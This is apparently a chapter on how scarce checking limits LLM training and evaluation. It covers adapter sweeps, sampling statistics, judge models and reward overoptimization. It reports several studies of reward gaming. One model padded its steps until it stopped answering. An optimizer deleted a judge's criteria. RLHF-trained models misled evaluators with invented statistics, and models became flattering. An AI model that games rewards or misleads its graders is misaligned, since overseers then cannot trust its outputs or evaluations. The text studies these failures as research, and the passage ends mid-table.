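If room in the weights were the bottleneck, larger adapters should help. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found the opposite in a sweep of adapter ranks. They trained Qwen3 8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and changed only the rank:

| Rank | Parameters trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
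| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning, which changes about 8 billion parameters, reached 77.3 percent, so the number of parameters alone did not cause the collapse. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 128 attempts did not prevent it. Even the rank-64 adapter fell to 8.7 percent with the larger batches, and a repeat with a different random seed gave almost the same result. Two other kinds of adapter, which put more structure on the update, kept learning where the high-rank LoRA adapters failed.

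Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. They used the same recipe for every rank, and tuning it separately for the large adapters might have prevented the collapse. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that large adapters generally perform badly. It is better evidence that extra capacity brought no benefit, because the rank-1 adapter did at least as well as every larger LoRA adapter in the sweep.

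### What is scarce

These results suggest that reward-based training is limited by how much signal the checks provide rather than by the capacity of the weights. This conclusion holds for algorithms that learn from one reward per attempt, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It does not apply to supervised training on large datasets, where small adapters do run out of capacity.

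The scarcity is more serious when experts do the checking than when a program does. In the Thinking Machines run, a program compared 320,000 attempts with about 10,000 stored answers, which takes almost no time per attempt. The experts who graded business answers for *EuroExec* needed about 50 minutes for each. At that pace, 320,000 verdicts would take about 267,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 160 people. If each verdict were a pass or a fail, that year of work would give the model at most 40 kilobytes of information.

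### Few bits, aimed at the task

There is a good case against treating all bits alike. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning usually works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, and why it can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. Imitation supplies far more bits, because the model learns from every token rather than from a single reward for each attempt. The essay's explanation is that most of the bits in a demonstration concern incidental wording, which acts as noise, while every bit of reward concerns success.

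Morris and colleagues explain their results similarly. When a model attempts the same problem many times, the features that lead to success consistently coincide with the reward, and the irrelevant ones average out. In supervised training, the model can't distinguish the two using a single demonstration, so it has to store both.

A small experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford student project, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 37.5 percent of the test problems. Training with one pass/fail reward per attempt raised this to about 52 percent. Training with a grade on every token, based on the probability a larger model assigned to it, raised it only to about 43 percent. The token grades carried more information, but they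 measured resemblance to the larger model rather than correctness.

Training may also use only a small part of the information available to it. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries settings of up to four parameters and compares their success rates. Averaged over four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the search passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, compared with the 101,000 that reinforcement learning had used. The gains were only one to three points.

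The objection explains how so few bits can achieve so much, and it means that Ord's ratio should not be read as a ratio of usefulness. But the number of checks stays the same, and the well-aimed bits help mainly with the task they came from. They are also only as good as the reward. The essay sets aside the possibility that the reward measures the wrong thing, but this can happen in practice, as when the hidden tests for the invoice leave out gift cards.

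### Abilities that were already there

Another explanation for the tiny updates is that the model could nearly do the task already. Suppose it writes a correct fix for the invoice in one attempt out of eight. Picking out that fix takes 3 bits, while spelling out a 500-token fix to a model that knew no programming would take about 8,000 bits.

Morris and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that the parameters already contain the knowledge needed for school mathematics and that training changes the model's style, for instance by making its answers longer. They also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would help explain why other model families respond less to the training.

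The other experiments are consistent with this. Before training, the model in Gernitis's project solved 53.5 percent of problems in at least one of four tries, and after training it solved about as many in one try, though the two tests used somewhat different settings. Kazakov and Javat also trained Llama 3.1 8B and another 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus, on the hard problems that Qwen3 had learned to solve. Neither scored above 4 percent with any adapter. The formula predicts roughly this result, because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from pass/fail rewards, but the researchers point to differences in pretraining as an explanation.

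This objection seems largely right about the tiny adapters, and it narrows the conclusion. A modest number of checks can select among behaviours the model learned in pretraining, but can't teach it much that is new. Reinforcement learning can still produce new abilities. DeepMind's Go-playing systems used it to become far better than any human, but they played enormous numbers of games, and a program could always determine the winner. Most of a language model's behaviour comes from training on trillions of tokens that nobody checked, followed by relatively small adjustments based on checks.

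### Checking the steps

Checking the steps of each attempt can provide more information than checking only the final answer. OpenAI's PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, each with three possible values, so one labelled solution could carry up to 17 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a verdict on the final answer. The real figure is lower because most steps are correct and the labels are related. If each label only marked a step as right or wrong, and each step independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, 11 labels would carry about 5 bits.

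Step labels also show where an attempt went wrong. Suppose the model finds the duplicated discount but writes a patch that rounds the total incorrectly. Training on the failed test alone makes the whole attempt less probable, including the correct diagnosis. With a label on each step, training can discourage the rounding and keep the diagnosis. An expert's written comments could carry even more information. Either way, someone has to read the whole attempt, so the information gained per hour of checking rises less than the information per attempt.

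Developers can avoid that cost by having a model score the steps, but the scores are then a proxy. Gernitis also tested this, using a reward model that rated how promising each step looked without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy rose to about 48 percent and then fell to zero. The training method added up the step scores, so the model could increase its total reward by writing more steps. It kept adding them until it hit the length limit and stopped giving an answer. This happened at every adapter size and in full fine-tuning, so limited adapter capacity cannot explain it. A rank-1 adapter also matched full fine-tuning under all three kinds of reward, but each run had only 1,600 attempts, perhaps too few to use the full capacity of even the smallest adapter.

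Grading each token with a model can still help a run learn more from the checks it already has. Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher model on pass/fail rewards, then used it to grade every token their small adapter produced. On mathematics, the adapter's training rewards were 10 percent higher than when it learned from pass/fail rewards directly. The grades were useful because a program had checked the teacher's answers during the teacher's own training.

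## What a checked sample can prove about unchecked outputs

Checks also have to support claims about outputs that nobody looks at. Suppose engineers at the online shop check 3,000 of the model's bug fixes, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. The model may still make mistakes. If it gets one fix in 10,000 wrong, it will pass all 3,000 checks about 74 percent of the time.

### The rule of three

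Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one output. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* of them find no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent confidence limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

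p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean checks, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they would need 3 million clean checks. At 50 minutes each, the pace of the *EuroExec* experts, those checks would take about 1,500 people a year. A failure rate of one in a million would still mean 4,300 failures a day at the 4.3 billion daily messages estimated earlier for ChatGPT.

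One failure in the sample raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would need 4.7 million checks to support the same claim.

The rule assumes that every verdict is correct. If checkers miss half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If they raise false alarms as often as the *EuroExec* graders rejected other experts' ideal answers, they would reject about 230 of 3,000 perfect outputs, and someone would have to review each rejection before calling the sample clean.

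### A separate count for each kind of task

The limit applies to the whole mix of requests, and failures may be concentrated in one part of it. Suppose the model fails on every bug that involves both a discount code and a gift card, and on nothing else. If these bugs make up 0.05 percent of requests, the overall failure rate is 0.05 percent, which is within the limit that 3,000 clean checks allow, but every programmer with that kind of bug gets a bad fix.

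Developers who want a guarantee for each kind of task have to sample each kind separately. With 1,000 kinds, bounding the failure rate of each at 0.1 percent takes 3 million clean checks in total, and bounding each at one in a million takes 3 billion. If developers spread only 3,000 checks evenly, each kind gets three, and three clean checks are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

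Making 1,000 claims at 95 percent confidence also means that up to 50 of them could be expected to be wrong. To be 95 percent confident in all 1,000 limits at once, the developers need to replace the 3 in the rule with about 9.9. Each kind of task then needs 9,900 checks, for a total of 9.9 million. That is roughly the number of human-annotated examples Meta reported for all of Llama 3, and it would support only the claim that no kind of task fails more than once in 1,000 tries.

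### When the count starts again

All of these checks apply to one fixed model. When developers fine-tune it again, perhaps to repair a failure the checks uncovered, they change parameters that affect many other answers too. Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repaired program is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

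A good record with earlier versions gives only limited confidence in a new one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good releases in a row, that chance is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

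A product's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A language model's environment includes the instructions a company gives it, the tools it can use and the documents it reads. Suppose a developer releases four versions a year, each for use in ten settings, and wants to show an error rate below 0.1 percent on each of 1,000 kinds of task in every version and setting. If each combination needs 3,000 clean checks, the total is 3,000 × 1,000 × 4 × 10 = 120 million a year.

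The checks used in training can supply some of this evidence, although the model has been fitted to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that a very small update can't have memorised much, so its training score must largely carry over to new problems of the same kind. If the update takes up *C* bits and training used *m* problems, with many attempts at each, then with 95 percent confidence the true accuracy is below the training score by no more than about

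√((C × ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m)

This comes to about 10 percentage points for 7,500 problems and a 26-byte update, the size of the smallest one in the 13-parameter experiment. The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues calculated for their own models were within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. Such guarantees are useful for average accuracy but far too loose for rare failures. The proof also requires the problems to be a random sample independent of the original model, which is doubtful if its pretraining data included similar problems.

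A guarantee of either kind no longer holds when people start to use the model differently. If the shop begins to promote gift cards, bugs involving both a gift card and a discount code might grow from 0.05 percent of requests to 5 percent. The failure rate then rises a hundredfold even though the model hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues' method needs new labelled examples drawn from the new mix of requests. Use is likely to shift most when a better model comes out, because people give it work they wouldn't have trusted to the old one.

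### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft computers more than 30 years ago. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this requirement leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would therefore wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran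 10,000 copies.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from the progress of debugging. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

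The returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system's total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures less than quadrupled. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

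They also ask what a clean test shows about the future when there is no other evidence. They find that however long a system has run without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. If the same reasoning is applied to single answers, 3,000 clean checks would leave an even chance of a failure in the next 3,000 answers. ChatGPT receives that many prompts in about 0.06 seconds. An observer can end up confident in a much lower failure rate only by having good reasons to believe in it before testing. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop later took the same view of avionics, arguing that testing can put a bound on the rate of unsafe failures but not a low enough one.

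These results apply only partly to language models, for two reasons. First, most uses don't need aviation standards of reliability. A software shop can tolerate one bad fix in 1,000 if its own tests catch most of them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that a moderately dependable surgical robot might still be safer than a human surgeon. Second, testing can establish more when it is much faster than use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Language-model tasks have some of this advantage when a program can check the output, but not when a person has to. Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

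### Asking the same question again

A conventional program in a given state produces the same output every time it receives the same input. A language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can fix an invoice now and get the same one wrong an hour later. Checking one answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer even the same request again.

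*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The exam has 544 text and image questions, grouped into families of four close variants. Most people find the questions easy; one asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

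Each of these five models could solve every family, since it got at least one of several tries right. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

An average score from one try per question can't distinguish between very different models. One model might have a 97 percent chance of being right on every question. Another might always be right on 97 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest. Both score 97 percent, but a user can learn to avoid the second model's failures and can't predict the first's. If errors are independent, the first model completes a four-step job about 89 percent of the time and a 16-step job about 61 percent of the time.

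Scores on Humanity's First Exam don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove much, because 136 families is a small sample. By the rule of three, no failures on 136 random families would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2.2 percent. The questions also have to be replaced as models improve. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

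### Forecasting rare failures

Because a model's answers to the same request vary randomly, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, called its elicitation probability, instead of recording whether one answer was bad. If a request for a dangerous recipe produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a test that samples one answer will almost certainly show a refusal, but the elicitation probability of 0.001 shows that the risk isn't zero.

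The researchers then ask how large the highest elicitation probability will be among many more requests than they have tested. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the largest values often follow a simple pattern. If Q(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, the pattern is

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 request has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern holds, the one-in-10,000 request will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the one-in-100,000 request a probability of 10 percent. A developer could forecast this risk from a test of 1,000 requests,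 even though the test would probably have shown no harmful answers.

To test the method, the researchers generated large numbers of requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and made forecasts from small subsets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, were too low 72 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues also varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how often it would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. Their method again did better than the simpler one at forecasting how many instructions would lead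 to such choices.

This method is the best available answer to the older pessimism about testing, because it gets more information from each request than whether the model passed or failed. But the researchers tested it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. A day of ChatGPT traffic is more than 4 million times larger than a test set of 1,000 requests. The researchers expect the pattern to continue, and it may, but no one can confirm this without running the larger test.

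Butler and Finelli show how an extrapolation of this kind can go wrong. Suppose several teams write versions of the same program, and the versions vote on each output. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. If engineers concluded from this that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

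Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests come from the same mix as later ones. They did not study what happens when the mix changes, and they warn that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it.

The method also depends on recognising a bad answer quickly. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the model's probability of writing one specific harmful sentence, or a telltale keyword such as "bleach", which takes a single pass through the model. In a more realistic version, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for the keyword. At least a million answers is too many for experts to check, and a keyword search can't replace them when the task is fixing an invoice, because no keyword marks a wrong fix.

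*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to use importance sampling to estimate the risk of a single request from fewer samples. The method steers the model towards harmful behaviour so that harmful answers appear often, then weights each answer by how much less probable it is without the steering. It still requires a way to judge whether each answer is harmful.

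### Stretching a few labels with a judge

If expert labels are too expensive, developers can ask a judge model for millions of verdicts and use a small number of expert labels to correct its mistakes. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much this can save.

They begin with an existing method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of outputs, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Experts score a small random sample that the judge has scored as well. The estimate of the model's accuracy is

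judge's average on the large set + average of (expert score − judge score) on the small set

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. But the correction comes from a small sample, so it has random error too. If the judge is poor, this can make the estimate noisier than one that uses the expert labels alone. A refined version takes a weighted average of the two estimates, with the weight chosen to minimize random error.

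Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time. The judge confirms 90 percent of the right answers and catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verdicts on average fall as follows:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge's scores alone would give an estimate of 85 percent for the model's accuracy. The expert labels show that the judge underestimates accuracy by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 90 percent.

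The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. If *b* is the model's true accuracy, *p* the share of right answers that the judge confirms and *j* the share of all answers that it approves, then

ρ² = b/(1 − b) × (p − j)² / (j(1 − j))

Here that is 9 × 0.05² / (0.85 × 0.15), or about 0.18. Even with unlimited judge scores, the expert labels are worth at most

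1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. In this example the factor is about 1.21, so 1,000 expert labels do the work of about 1,214. The 95 percent margin of error shrinks from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.7. The best weight on the judge-based estimate is about 0.35. With a weight of 1, the margin would be 2.2 points, and the developers would have done better to ignore the judge.

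Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor can't be beaten by any method that is correct on average, uses random samples and treats the judge as a black box. Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. The factor then can't exceed 2, however many outputs the judge scores. The example meets this condition because the judge is right about 870 answers in 1,000 and the model gets 900 right.

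Counting mistakes shows why there is a limit. Suppose the model fails 100 times and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes, each either a missed failure or a false alarm. If the judge catches 60 failures, it misses 40, so it must raise at least 60 false alarms. In general, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, so at most half of its rejections are correct. When failures are rare, ρ² is close to the share of rejections that are correct multiplied by the share of failures caught, so it can't be much above one half. The full theorem also covers the case where failures are common.

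The limit matters most for new frontier models, which may well be better than any available judge. It applies to estimating a failure rate, so it doesn't directly reduce the 3 million clean checks needed to rule out a rate of one in a million. Even if it did halve that number, 1.5 million checks would remain.

A judge's rate of agreement with people can be misleading, although developers often cite it to defend the judge. A judge that approved everything would agree with the experts on 90 percent of this model's answers and provide no information. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a model's accuracy by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. At 99 percent agreement, two models would have to differ by more than 2 percentage points before the judge's scores alone could reliably rank them.

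In the worst case, a judge ranks models in reverse order of accuracy. This happens when the judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model gets right all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge then marks a model wrong exactly when the model is right and the judge isn't, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

The savings in the experiments were even smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the researchers used leading models of 2024 to judge others. The possible saving stayed below a factor of 2, often well below, for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot replies, the saving with GPT-4 as the judge came close to a factor of 2 for some models but never reached it. The researchers also tried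 letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. This always increased the saving, but it still stayed below a factor of 2 for models about as good as the judge or better.

The theorem's limit grows in proportion to the judge's advantage over the model, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises it from 2 to 4. A judge can have such an advantage if checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or if developers have plenty of data to train a specialised checker. Dorner and colleagues also looked at grouping the outputs and sampling each group separately, but for frontier models this rarely took the saving in expert labels above a factor of 2. The same limit applies to human checkers. If crowd workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model, their labels can save at most half of the expert labels.

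### Accepting some bias

The theorem covers only methods that are correct on average. A method that tolerates a small bias can sometimes have a smaller total error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use the expert labels to find a plausible range for the share of failures the judge catches and another for the share of good answers it wrongly rejects. Then they look for the failure rate that best explains all the data while keeping both shares within those ranges.

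In the invoice example, suppose 1,000 expert labels include 100 failures, of which the judge caught 60. With the settings that Shen and colleagues use, the judge's catch rate has a range of about 54 to 65 percent, and the method considers only catch rates within this range. This makes the estimate steadier when there are few labels, but the ranges are only 75 percent intervals, and the estimate is biased when a true rate falls outside its range.

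On synthetic and real evaluation tasks, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods that treat all outputs as one group. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative. Squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so achieving a 30 percent reduction by labeling alone would take about 43 percent more expert labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

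## What happens when training outruns the check

A proxy reward that is right most of the time can still damage a model if developers train against it for too long. At first the model gets better at what the reward was meant to measure. Later its score keeps rising mostly because it gives more answers that the reward overrates, while true quality falls.

### Choosing the highest score

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes *n* answers to one request and developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose half of the model's fixes for the invoice bug plainly fail, and the reward model scores them 0. Another 49 percent are correct and score 1. The remaining 1 percent are confident rewrites with a friendly explanation and a rounding error, and the reward model mistakenly scores them 2.

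The reward model picks a faulty rewrite whenever the *n* fixes include one. It picks a correct fix when they include at least one correct fix and no faulty rewrites, which has probability 0.99^*n* − 0.5^*n*.

| Fixes to choose from | Average score of the chosen fix | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 49% |
| 6 | 1.04 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | less than 0.01% |

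Choosing among six fixes nearly doubles the success rate. Beyond six, each extra fix is more likely to add a faulty rewrite than a correct fix that was missing. The reward model misjudges only one fix in 100, but searching for the highest score finds those fixes.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect without any explicit choice. By the earlier formula for its ideal solution, 78 percent of the model's fixes would be correct with a penalty of β = 0.5. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, only 25 percent would be correct, and nearly all the rest would be faulty rewrites.

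Some scoring errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals true quality plus independent random noise, both following bell curves. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, quality keeps rising, but half as fast as the score. Quality can fall only if the errors are unusually large for some kinds of answer, or if they grow as the model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

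*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report by one engineer, describes a large failure of this kind. A judge model rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite deleted all the grading criteria. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The selection step therefore chose the instructions without grading criteria as the best version.

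### How far training can go

Earlier researchers had often seen true quality fall when training went too far. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set out to measure this effect. Because human comparisons would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

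They measured the distance from the starting model as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. Doubling β halves both the peak's height and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

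Larger reward models raised the peak. More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times didn't improve the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although the larger one gained less because it started from a higher level.

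In these experiments, the widely used penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It did not improve quality at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the highest true gain grew roughly as √(log M). The pattern held for proxies of three sizes, and when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

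Their theory explains why the gain grows so slowly. Labels let developers pick the best of the labeled responses, and the best of M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1 million comparisons to 10 million raises it by about 8 percent. Doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The safe amount of training also grows slowly, with ten times as many comparisons justifying only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

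For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M. With log M, going from 1 million to 10 million comparisons would give a gain of about 17 percent, which is still small for ten times the labelling. All the comparisons came from the starting model, so the result does not cover labels that developers collect as training proceeds.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

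In these experiments the gold score is correct by definition. People can also be wrong about which answer is better, and training may then exploit their mistakes as well as the reward model's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a short program. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot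 study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The outputs covered 250 questions per task and came from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which model had produced each one.

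| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

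The result became a standard example of training that teaches a model to mislead people, but its QuALITY half now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

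Chandna and colleagues then reran the general reward model setting with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human study. In the APPS setting, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

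In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also shorten inputs. They say they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real people have no time to check long documents against every answer. That is a fair description of many checks, but the original paper does not mention it. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading, though it is better evidence about the narrower case in which the grader cannot see the facts that decide whether an answer is right.

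Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Flattery is a related problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's existing beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

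### Retraining the grader on an expert's comments

Developers could instead stop when quality starts to fall, ask an expert what went wrong and correct the grader before training continues. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much expert time this takes. They wanted to train on tasks that no program can verify, where experts can judge the work but have time to review only a little of it.

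A stronger language model served as the expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each one and scored it out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed AI safety project, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the plans. The everyday grader in each task was a copy of the model in training, so it was no more capable than the model it graded.

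Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert reviews. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the full performance gap and report how much of it each method that needs fewer expert reviews recovers.

| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
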